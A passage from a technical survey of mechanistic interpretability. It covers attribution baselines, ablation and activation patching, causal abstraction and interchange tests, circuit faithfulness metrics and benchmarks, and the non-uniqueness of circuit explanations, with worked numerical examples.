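Most of these methods and measures need a substitute for a missing word. Programs use zero vectors, end-of-text tokens, or replacements suggested by another language model. A model may behave oddly when given a zero vector because its training included none, and the score then partly measures that behavior. A plausible replacement avoids this problem but changes what the score measures. If "ball" replaces "cube", the score compares "cube" with "ball" instead of with an absent word.

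Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, try to solve this during training. In this August 2026 paper from the company Guide Labs, they call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict what happens when someone changes the input or an internal variable:

|Δℓ − Δℓ̂| ≤ ξ

Here Δℓ is the observed change in the logit, Δℓ̂ is the change predicted from the scores, and ξ is the allowed error. The second condition, validity, requires that training prepared the model for changes of this kind.

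Their model, Steerling-8B, is a masked diffusion language model, so it learned to work with missing words and its mask token is a natural baseline. Just before the output, an added module splits the model's final vector into contributions from more than 33,000 labeled concepts, a larger set of unlabeled ones and a remainder. Because the last step is linear, the logit of a token y is exactly

ℓ(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

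where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is the remainder. If "sports" contributes 1.5 to a logit, setting its activation to zero at that point lowers the logit by exactly 1.5. According to Madsen and colleagues, Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

The exact agreement covers only the step from the concepts to the logit. An ordinary transformer computes the concept activations, and the sum doesn't explain how. Users steer the model by adding a concept's direction in earlier layers, and the sum doesn't exactly predict the effect of that change.

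For input words, the guarantee is weaker. Madsen and colleagues use integrated gradients from the mask token to the real word and say the model was trained on the states along this path. But training masks whole tokens, so it covers the two ends of the path and not the mixtures in between. Even with a good baseline, the scores may not match the effect of masking a word. When two words duplicate each other, as in the OR model, integrated gradients can give each a score of 1/2 even though masking either one alone changes nothing. Leave-one-out with the mask token gives each word a score of zero, which is by definition the effect of masking it alone, but a reader could wrongly conclude from the two zeros that masking both would also change nothing.

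## How is a claim about a model's internal process tested?

The result of an internal test depends on exactly what the researcher changes. For example, masking one of two duplicate words in a prompt can leave the output unchanged, and so can removing one of two attention heads that do the same job. In the weakest tests, researchers only look for information in the activations. In the strongest, they swap one intermediate value for another and check whether the output changes to the answer their explanation predicted.

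### Reading, removing and replacing activations

Sawant and Krejčí point out that finding a property with a probe doesn't show whether or how the model uses that information. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be there in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

Ablation tests whether a component matters by replacing its output. If the model then fails, the original output contributed to the behavior on those inputs, but the failure doesn't show what it contributed. The result also depends on the replacement. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that replacing the output with its average over similar prompts, or with its value on another prompt, removes only the information that varies between those prompts. Setting the output to zero also removes the information they share,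 and later layers may then receive activations unlike any they normally process.

Activation patching can show more because it inserts specific information into the model. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher stores one component's activation from the first run and inserts it into the second run. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

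Researchers usually measure the effect on the difference between two logits, here "Paris" minus "Rome". Suppose it is 3.0 on the Eiffel Tower prompt (the clean run), −1.0 on the Colosseum prompt (the corrupted run), and 2.0 on the Colosseum prompt after patching. The patch has recovered

(2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.0 / 4.0 = 75%

of the difference between the runs. The percentage depends on the measure. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible answers, the probability of "Paris" would be 27% in the corrupted run, 88% after patching and 95% in the clean run, a recovery of about 90%.

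Restoring a component to the corrupted run and removing it from the clean run can give opposite results. Suppose two components, A and B, both carry the landmark's location:

| How A and B work together | Restoring only A to the corrupted run | Removing only A from the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| either one is enough | 100% recovery | no effect |
| both are necessary | no recovery | complete loss |

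When either of two components, A or B, is enough to produce a behavior, restoring A after both have been disrupted makes it look fully responsible, while removing A alone makes it look irrelevant. Both measurements are correct, but the first tests whether A is sufficient and the second whether it is necessary. This happens in GPT-2 small, where backup name mover heads take over when the ordinary ones are missing. Researchers can detect this redundancy by running both tests and by patching components in pairs.

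Patching a component changes the input to every later component that uses its output, whereas path patching limits the change to one route. In GPT-2 small, for example, a researcher could replace the output of the S-inhibition heads only where the name movers compute their queries. If the answer changes, the S-inhibition heads influence it by redirecting the name movers' attention. The test measures the route's effect on the answer but doesn't identify the information the route carries.

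### Predicting an answer that neither run would give

Researchers can test what information an activation holds by comparing the network with a short program whose variables they understand. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the program has the same effect as changing the activations that supposedly hold that variable.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes the sum of the first two and then adds the third. The researcher runs it on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 6, 9, and copies the activations that should hold the first sum from the second run into the first. The hypothesis predicts 4 + 6 + 3 = 13. Other possibilities lead to other answers:

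| What the copied activations hold | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| the sum of the first two numbers | 13 |
| the sum of the last two numbers | 16 |
| only the first number | 9 |
| the final answer | 19 |
| nothing that the network uses | 6 |

Neither run would normally produce 13, so this is the same kind of test as the swap from Texas to California in the Dallas example. One success could be luck, so researchers repeat the swap on many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the program's answer. Even an accuracy of 100% supports the program only for the inputs and swaps the researchers tried.

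Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead makes replacements that should not change the model's answers if the hypothesis is correct. If the hypothesis is that some activations hold only the sum of the first two numbers, a researcher can replace those from a run on 3 and 5 with those from a run on 2 and 6, because both pairs sum to 8. If a component is irrelevant under the hypothesis, its replacement can come from a run on any other input. The researcher makes these replacements throughout the network, and if the answers get worse, the hypothesis is missing something. A very vague hypothesis can pass because it allows hardly any replacements. The full method also treats every path from input to output separately. Miller and colleagues left this kind of test out of their experiments because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

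### What a good circuit should do

Researchers judge a proposed circuit by three criteria. It is sufficient if it behaves like the full model when they ablate everything else, and most faithfulness scores measure this. It is complete if the rest of the network can't do the task without it. It is minimal if removing any part makes it perform worse.

These criteria can conflict. If components A and B back each other up, a circuit with only A is sufficient and minimal but incomplete, because B still does the task when A is missing. A circuit with both is sufficient and complete but not minimal, because it still works if either is removed. The original study of indirect object identification dealt with this by removing other heads before testing whether a given head mattered. Backups are also one reason a behavior may have several valid circuits.

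*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turns the criteria into three strict statistical tests. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should each score higher on 40% to 60% of the inputs. In the independence test, the scores of the network without the circuit should be statistically unrelated to the full model's. In the minimality test, removing any edge of the circuit should have a larger effect than removing an irrelevant edge that the researchers added at random.

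| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| two programs compiled into transformers | pass | pass | pass |
| induction, toy model | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation, toy model | fail | fail | pass |
| indirect object, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| later year, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

Shi and colleagues found that none of the four circuits researchers had identified in trained models was equivalent to the full model it came from. They could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit and about half from the later-year circuit with little loss of faithfulness. Both circuits were still more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, so they are far from arbitrary.

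The passes are less certain than the failures because a circuit passes the equivalence or independence test if the data don't reveal a problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss one. They also found that the damage from removing a circuit can be misleading. In both GPT-2 small circuits, replacing the circuit's activations with those from an altered prompt reduced faithfulness more than replacing all of the model's activations did, but this didn't happen when the activations were replaced with zeros.

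A set of units can also be sufficient only because researchers set its activations artificially high. *WASD* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) searched for the smallest sets of units that keep Gemma-2-2B's next token the same when the prompt changes, for example when a neutral phrase is added in front. On a sentiment task, an average of 1.5 units kept the token the same for 92% of the changed prompts, compared with 46% for the three strongest units from an attribution graph. But the method held its units at 6.5 times their highest recorded activation. At that strength a unit may simply promote one particular word, and Yu and colleagues warn that too large a multiplier reduces the analysis to one neuron's preferred output. The result therefore shows that these units can control the answer, but not that the model normally relies on them alone.

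### When the score depends on the ablation

The indirect-object circuit's faithfulness of 87% comes from one way of testing it. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then repeated the test on the indirect-object circuit using different ablation methods.

When Miller and colleagues ablated individual edges instead of whole heads, the typical score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favored the correct name more strongly than the full model did. Scores fell when the researchers used activations from another prompt instead of average activations, or stopped distinguishing between token positions. Part of the spread came from how the scores were calculated. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2, comparing the averages gives 100%, but averaging the percentages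 for each prompt (75% and 200%) gives 137.5%. The original study compared the averages, which gave the lower score on the real data too.

A good average can also hide poor results on individual prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, so on many prompts the circuit doesn't reproduce the model's behavior.

Some of these choices have a clear answer. For example, researchers should test a circuit specified as a set of edges by ablating edges. Other choices change what the circuit must do. Every prompt in the indirect-object task calls for a name, so replacing activations with their averages over these prompts preserves the information that a name should come next. Setting activations to zero removes that information, so the circuit must also include the components that make the model predict a name. Miller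 and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a correct circuit until researchers also specify the ablation and the measure. The 87% is therefore hard to compare with a score from another study.

### Patching along a path the model doesn't use

A feature may be a direction in a component's activations, so researchers also patch single directions. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can produce the expected output by an unexpected route. Their toy network takes a number x, computes three hidden values and returns y:

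h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

The network copies x to the output through h₃. On ordinary inputs, h₁ has no effect on the output and h₂ is always zero. Patching a run with x = 1 from a run with x = 5, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2h₂ + h₃ = 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, which is what a successful swap of x should give, even though h₃ hasn't changed. The patch used the difference in h₁ to activate h₂, a path that is dormant on every ordinary input.

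Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. They looked for a direction that encodes the order of the two names in an indirect-object sentence, using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as desired.

| What they patched | Reduction in the logit difference | Answers that switched names |
|---|---|---|
| learned direction in one MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
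| the whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching one direction inside the MLP removed almost half of the model's preference for the correct answer, even though patching the whole MLP didn't weaken that preference. When the researchers took out the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. The same check on the direction in the residual stream left a reduction of 127.5%. They concluded that patching the MLP direction makes the model appear to use a variable there that it doesn't normally use.

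Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They show that h₃, the one value in the toy network that everyone agrees carries x, fails the same check. Patching along h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, but only to 1.8 after they remove the part of that direction that cancels out in the output formula.

They also think that an interchange accuracy of 4% means the search found nothing. A logit measure can exaggerate a trivial effect. If the probability of the correct name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference shrinks by about half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit measure because several components often share a task. If three components each removed half of the preference for the correct name, together they would reverse the answer.

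Wu and colleagues have shown that the check is unreliable. Their own best accuracies were also about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. Still, if patching a direction works and patching the whole component doesn't, a claim about the direction needs more evidence than the successful patch. Wu and colleagues add that researchers should train such directions on many examples and test them on new ones. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only insert the other prompt's answer.

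### A common benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, fixed the models, the prompts and their altered versions so that researchers can compare methods. The tasks are indirect objects, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice questions. The circuit part uses the same faithfulness formula as Arora and colleagues' neuron study. It evaluates circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model upward, and calculates two scores:

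performance ratio = ∫ f(k) dk

model distance = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the model's edges. A high performance ratio means the method finds components that help with the task. The model distance is zero if circuits of every size match the full model, including its mistakes, so it is more relevant than the performance ratio to explanations of the model's process. In one case the performance ratio reached 3.20 because the circuits favored the right answer much more strongly than the full model did.

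*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a competition on this benchmark in November 2025. The table gives model distances, where lower is better. The basic method is edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge. One submission kept only edges whose estimated effect had a consistent sign across samples.

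| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Questions about colors, Llama-3.1 8B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| edge attribution, averages | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| edge attribution, altered prompts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| the same with integrated gradients on activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
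| consistent edges only | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – |

The best methods are close to perfect on the indirect-object task, but the top submission on that task did much worse on the color questions. The results also depend on the type of ablation. The benchmark tests every circuit with activations from altered prompts, which may favor methods that also use them to find the circuit. In a network with a known circuit, the version that used averages instead identified the true edges slightly better (0.78 against 0.73, where 1 is perfect), so a low model distance doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right edges.

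The other part of the benchmark tests whether a method can locate a variable such as the position of the correct answer. Mueller and colleagues found that distributed alignment search did best and that sparse autoencoder features did no better than the ordinary entries of the activation vector. In the competition, one team improved on the earlier results with nonlinear methods.

### Testing a diffusion model

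The benchmark covers only language models. In image diffusion, the picture changed by an intervention at one denoising step becomes the input to the next, so a small effect can grow or disappear before the picture is finished. Patching between two runs is also harder to interpret after the first step, because the runs no longer have the same noisy picture. To measure an intervention's immediate effect, a researcher can give the denoiser the same noisy picture with and without the intervention and compare its two estimates. To measure the effect on the final picture, the researcher can intervene at one step and let the sampler finish.

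A finished picture has no obvious counterpart to a logit difference. A person or a vision-language model has to judge whether it still shows a baseball bat, for example, and the two can disagree considerably, as they did in *DifFRACT*. Labelers who know which pictures came from an intervention may also see the effect they expect. *DifFRACT*'s tests therefore used blind labeling, in which labelers don't know this and see the pictures in random order. It also helps to fix the categories beforehand, including one for ruined pictures, and to report how often independent labelers agree.

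The starting noise strongly influences the picture, so researchers should compare pictures in seed-matched pairs, which use the same noise with and without the intervention. If the sampler adds fresh noise along the way, that noise has to match too. Suppose 50 of 100 pictures have the requested color without the intervention and 60 have it with the intervention. Researchers need the pairs to see how many pictures gained the color and how many lost it. If 10 gained it and none lost it, a result at least that good would occur by chance about once in a thousand experiments, assuming changes in either direction were equally likely. If 30 gained it and 20 lost it, the probability would be about one in ten.

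Multiplying a feature by a large factor, such as −15 or −60, can push the activations far outside their normal range. The picture may then change because the later layers receive unfamiliar input, whatever the feature represents. To check for this, researchers can compare the changed activations with ordinary ones, repeat the test at lower strengths, and make a change of the same size in a random direction. Copying an activation from another real run is less disruptive, but patching one direction can still produce a combination that never occurs naturally, as the toy network shows.

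To show that an explanation picks out the right features, researchers need to compare the effect of intervening on them with the effect of intervening on other features. Both sets should contain the same number of features, as in the stop-sign experiment, and the interventions should cover the same denoising steps at the same strength. Even then, one set may be active at ten image positions and the other at a thousand. Matching the total change in activations as well makes it less likely that one set had a larger effect only because the intervention on it was larger.

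## Is there one correct mechanism for each behavior?

Two networks can learn the same task in different ways, as the shape-drawing models did with different text encoders. Even for a single trained network, whose weights are fixed, more than one explanation of a behavior may pass the same test. Researchers still often write about "the circuit" for a task, as if it were settled that there is only one.

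### A network small enough to list every explanation

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched exhaustively for competing mechanisms in a small network. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own, and 85 gave the right answer every time.

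For each of these circuits, they tried to interpret every neuron as a logic gate by choosing a threshold that separates activations meaning 0 from those meaning 1. An interpretation was valid if the gates matched the activations throughout the circuit. Each circuit had 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500. The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two logical formulas for XOR and searching for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each formula.

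Their data on another XOR network of the same size show how two readings can conflict. One of its circuits has 24 valid readings, two of which use the same formula:

output = (not both inputs on) and not (both inputs off)

These two readings assign the intermediate values to opposite neurons. This is possible because each neuron has three levels of activation, so the threshold can go in either of two places. For the first neuron, the levels are:

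| Inputs | Activation | Reading A: "not both on" | Reading B: "both off" |
|---|---|---|---|
| both off | above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| one on | between −0.003 and 0.321 | 1 | 0 |
| both on | below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

Both readings fit every ordinary run, but they predict different results for a swap. Suppose both inputs are on, and a researcher replaces the first neuron's activation with its activation from a run with only one input on. Under reading A, the neuron's value changes from 0 to 1, so the output should become 1. Under reading B, the value stays at 0, so the output should too. At least one of the readings would fail this test.

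Swap tests eliminate many rival explanations, but more than one can remain. Of 56 formulas for XOR that the researchers listed, four passed in this network.

As the hidden layers of networks trained on XOR went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, so spare capacity may be part of the cause. XOR is also an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs that can be used to tell explanations apart. A language model has far more inputs, but it also has far more components that could form competing explanations.

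### Different edges, same copying

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of random words, so that "A B C D … A B C" leads to "D". They drew the words from four frequency bands and added a mixed condition. Using three word samples per condition in each model, they obtained 75 circuits. They found the circuits with ACDC, a program that removes every edge that barely affects the output.

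The table gives the edge overlap between circuits and shows what happened when the researchers added the edges found in only one condition to those common to all five.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy gain on that condition | Accuracy gain on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
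| Pythia 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

Edges found only for rare words helped almost as much with other words, which is evidence against a separate mechanism for rare words. The researchers also copied activations between runs with words from different frequency bands. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the copied activation at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both words came from the same band.

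These tests would be uninformative if they always gave this result, so Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two known routes. A cue determined whether the model had to copy from the prompt or recall a memorized pair. In these models, the edges specific to one route did not help with the other.

The Pythia circuits are still not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on more common words, but circuits found with more common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger number of edges in the circuits for rarer words.

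### When the analyst changes the method

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts using circuit discovery would document the same logic. The test case was GPT-2 small performing indirect object identification. Mahale varied seven choices in the analysis, such as the type of ablation, the measure of success and the sample of prompts, using only options from published implementations. A fixed program turned each resulting circuit into a statement of its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers.

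Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a statement. Two randomly chosen analyses produced different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) described a large circuit in early layers, and the second most common (28%) described a small circuit in late layers.

These two statements may describe parts of the same process, although Mahale calls them contradictory. The known circuit for this task starts with duplicate token heads and ends with name movers in late layers, so a very small circuit might contain only the end. Circuit size explains much of the disagreement. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the rate fell to 27%, against 38% for random circuits. The comparisons in that 27% still placed the behavior in different parts of the model.

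Mahale also concludes that these circuits are not interchangeable, the opposite of what Makou and colleagues found. The evidence is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two circuits in a pair were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, which is about what chance would produce (κ = 0.015). Knowing which examples one circuit got right therefore barely helps predict which ones the other got right.

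The studies reached opposite conclusions partly because they varied different things. Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the method fixed, and in models above 70 million parameters, each circuit recovered at least 80% of its model's accuracy. Mahale changed the ablation and the measure, which Miller and colleagues argued help define what a circuit has to do. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 edges. The smallest circuits got only about half the examples right, so they are not equivalent explanations of how the model does the task.

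Another reason is that the two studies measured agreement differently. Makou and colleagues found that pairs of circuits in the four larger Pythia models agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, but they did not correct for chance. Average accuracy in these models ranged from 88% to 96%. Two circuits with unrelated mistakes would agree on 79% of examples at the lower accuracy and 92% at the higher one, so κ, which corrects for chance agreement, might be close to zero here too. The evidence for a shared mechanism comes from the transfer and swap experiments, and Mahale's study had no comparable experiments. A low κ doesn't rule out a shared mechanism, because cutting different edges could cause mistakes on different examples.

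### How many neurons does it take?

Researchers often show that a group of neurons matters by changing the whole group at once. For example, the interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, and the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from Scar to Simba. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied how much of such a group is necessary by selecting groups of 12 neurons in three other models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and measuring all 4,096 subsets of each group.

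Each question took two steps to answer, as in "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" Yavuz ran the model on the first step alone, which asks for the main character, and copied the 12 neurons' activations into a run on the full question. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, which is Simba in this example. Copying random neurons' activations never had this effect. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subsets had four, seven and eight neurons in the three models.

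In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the answer. Such pairs were more common when the model's output was less certain. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the logit of the correct answer was less than 4 above that of the intermediate one, but in only 4 of the 13 cases with a larger gap. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after looking at some of the results, so this pattern needs a new test.

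Two disjoint subsets of the 12 neurons could each reverse the preference simply because the neurons' effects roughly added up. Suppose each neuron lowers the gap by 0.5. With a gap of 2, any five neurons reverse the preference, and the group contains two separate sets of five. With a gap of 4, it takes nine, and any two sets of nine overlap. Two disjoint subsets may therefore be parts of one additive mechanism with more neurons than it needs, rather than two separate mechanisms.

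### Are the rivals really rivals?

Some rival explanations may be parts of one larger explanation that includes backup routes, like the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. When other researchers ablated important attention heads, they saw later layers compensate, which they call the Hydra effect.

Finding several circuits doesn't prove that a model has several routes. Makou and colleagues point out that the search may be unstable, or that several small sets of edges may work equally well. Their results support both explanations but don't rule out that the model really has several routes. When they removed a circuit and kept all the other edges, accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero, so the remaining edges apparently didn't contain a complete second route. Removing several circuits separately and together would test for multiple routes more directly.

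Another reply is that a coarser description can be unique even when the set of components is not. Almost all the previous-token and induction heads that do the copying were in the core shared by all conditions, so one two-step algorithm summarizes circuits with very different edges. In the XOR network, a variable for the number of inputs that are on (zero, one or two) could replace both rival readings of the first neuron.

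Testing whole components instead of individual edges can also make a very incomplete circuit look faithful. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing edge of the components in the common core, instead of only the selected ones, the core's accuracy in the largest Pythia model rose by 85 percentage points. Coarse descriptions don't guarantee agreement either. Mahale's statements still differed 57% of the time when they named only the part of the model.

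Stricter criteria can rule out some candidate explanations. Preferring the simplest circuit seems a weak criterion, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an algorithm. Méloux and colleagues also found that this preference still left more than one candidate. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify whatever it leaves out.

Better controls also help distinguish between explanations. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero on questions about capital cities, which reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%. Zeroing random neurons did almost nothing, which suggested that the 12 were important. Replacing their activations with those from other capital questions also did almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal and showed no sign of carrying information about a particular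 capital.

### When the alignment map does the work

The results of swap tests also depend on where a researcher looks for a variable. An alignment map φ converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. The researcher replaces some of these coordinates with values from another run and converts the result back with φ⁻¹. In distributed alignment search the map is linear, so each variable lies along fixed directions.

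Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it if the map φ is unrestricted. The most important assumptions are that each layer's activations identify the input exactly and that every possible output can be reached from some activation in each layer. A complicated enough φ can then work out the input, calculate the algorithm's variable and store it in a coordinate. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can choose an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires, so the map does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

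This also happened when Sutter and colleagues trained maps to test an algorithm for indirect object identification that first determines the order of the names. With nonlinear maps, the algorithm reached 100% interchange accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from the start of training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained.

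Perfect interchange accuracy is therefore weak evidence if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. The problem is less serious for the swap from Texas to California, because the transcoder behind those features was trained to reproduce MLP outputs, not to make swaps succeed. Linear maps also have some justification beyond convenience, because attention heads and MLPs begin by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix and can therefore directly use information stored along a direction.

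Networks may still store some information nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. Researchers can at least report scores for maps of varying complexity and repeat the test on the same network with random weights. If the untrained network scores just as well, the result is not evidence of a learned mechanism.

### What a researcher can still claim

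A successful swap shows that certain activations can control the answer, even if others can too. Likewise, finding a second sufficient circuit doesn't refute the claim that the first is sufficient, as long as that claim specifies the ablation and the prompts. But researchers need to search for alternatives before claiming that a circuit is the only one or that the rest of the model plays no part.

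Researchers can also base their claims on what the surviving explanations have in common. Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three independent searches and keeping only the edges that most of them find. In the four larger Pythia models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Mahale suggests reporting what share of defensible analyses supports the claim, so that a regulator could see how much it depends on the analyst.

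How much it matters whether an explanation is unique depends on its purpose. Méloux and colleagues note that classical mechanics has two standard formulations that describe the world differently but make identical predictions, and physicists use both. Similarly, someone who only wants to predict a model's answers can use either of two circuits that agree on the relevant inputs. But a developer who disables one circuit to stop a harmful behavior can't ignore the other, because it may still produce that behavior.

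## When does a process explanation tell more than an input-output attribution?

Two circuits in one network can give the same answers, and so can two programs. Suppose two programs each take the name of a US city and return the capital of its state. One uses a single table that pairs each city with its state capital, so Dallas and Houston are both paired with Austin. The other looks up the city's state, stores it, and then looks up that state's capital.

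The two-step and one-table programs agree on every input, so testing more inputs can't distinguish them, and any attribution method that satisfies implementation invariance gives them the same scores. A researcher can distinguish them by changing the stored state. Replacing Texas with California partway through a run on Dallas makes the two-step program return Sacramento, while the one-table program has no stored state to replace.

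Someone who only wants to look up capitals can use either program without knowing which one is running. The difference matters when it helps predict something, such as the effect of an edit. If Texas moved its capital to Houston, changing one entry would correct the two-step program for every Texan city, but the one-table program would need a change to each city's entry. A developer who wants to update a fact in a language model faces the same problem, and the model may use both methods, as Haiku apparently did on the Dallas prompt.

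Unlike these programs, trained networks that agree on familiar inputs often differ on new ones. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained many transformers to classify sequences, such as strings of brackets. All of them were perfect on familiar data but behaved differently on unfamiliar data. For example, a network that only counts brackets would accept ")(", while one that checks nesting would reject it. Networks with a particular kind of attention head usually applied the nesting rule to new sequences, so researchers could predict the rule from a network's structure. In one version of the experiment, however, ablations didn't change the behavior on new data. An internal structure can therefore indicate which rule a network follows without being the mechanism that implements it.

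### The case for a single family

Zhang and colleagues think that researchers exaggerate the divide between these methods. They point out that each main technique for scoring inputs has a counterpart for training examples and another for parts of the model:

| Technique | Words of the prompt | Training examples | Parts of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| remove one and compare | delete a word | retrain without an example | ablate or patch a head |
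| Shapley values | add words to different sets of words | add examples to different training sets | add neurons to different sets of neurons |
| gradients | sensitivity of the output to a word's vector | similarity between the gradients of two examples | sensitivity of the output to an activation |
| linear fit | predict outputs for partial prompts | predict outputs of models trained on part of the data | predict outputs after removing groups of components |

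The similarity is sometimes exact. To estimate what happens when an activation changes from a to a′, attribution patching computes

(a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

where m is the measured output. With a word's vector in place of the activation, this is an ordinary gradient score for an input.

Zhang and colleagues also cite a proof that eight popular input attribution methods fit a simple model to the network near one input. The methods differ only in which nearby inputs they use and how they measure the error. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that scores for training examples and components may have a similar common form. They also concede that sparse autoencoders don't fit their table.

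There is good evidence that attribution techniques developed for inputs also work inside a model. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used gradients to predict whether removing a single feature would raise or lower the output. Across four pairs of model and autoencoder, the predictions were right in 91% to 97% of cases where the removal had any effect. Predictions based on linear probes were right in only 17% to 35%.

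### What gets lost in a sum

A process graph can be turned into scores for tokens. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) takes the contributions of transcoder features, as in an attribution graph, and adds them up by token position to produce a token influence graph.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) computes both a process explanation and an input-output attribution from one graph. Each path runs from an input token through particular components to the output, and the token's attribution score is the sum over all its paths. On the indirect-object task, the paths showed the model suppressing the repeated name. Consistent with this, the second occurrence of the name scored lower than an arbitrary name in the same position. This agreement isn't independent confirmation, since both results come from the same graph.

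A process explanation lists the paths through which an input affects an output, while an input-output attribution gives only their total. The paths can't be recovered from the total, even though the two methods may belong to the same mathematical family. Suppose "Dallas" contributes 0.9 to the logit for "Austin" through a Texas feature and 0.3 through a shortcut. In another model, all 1.2 comes through the shortcut. "Dallas" scores 1.2 in both, but suppressing the Texas feature would affect only the first model.

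### Matching outputs and matching steps

The one-table program perfectly explains the two-step program if we compare only their outputs. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, it is behaviorally faithful but not explanatorily faithful, because it has no step that matches the two-step program's stored state.

Explanatory faithfulness doesn't apply to input scores because they contain no intermediate states. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore treats "what features mattered for this prediction?" and "what does the model compute?" as separate questions.

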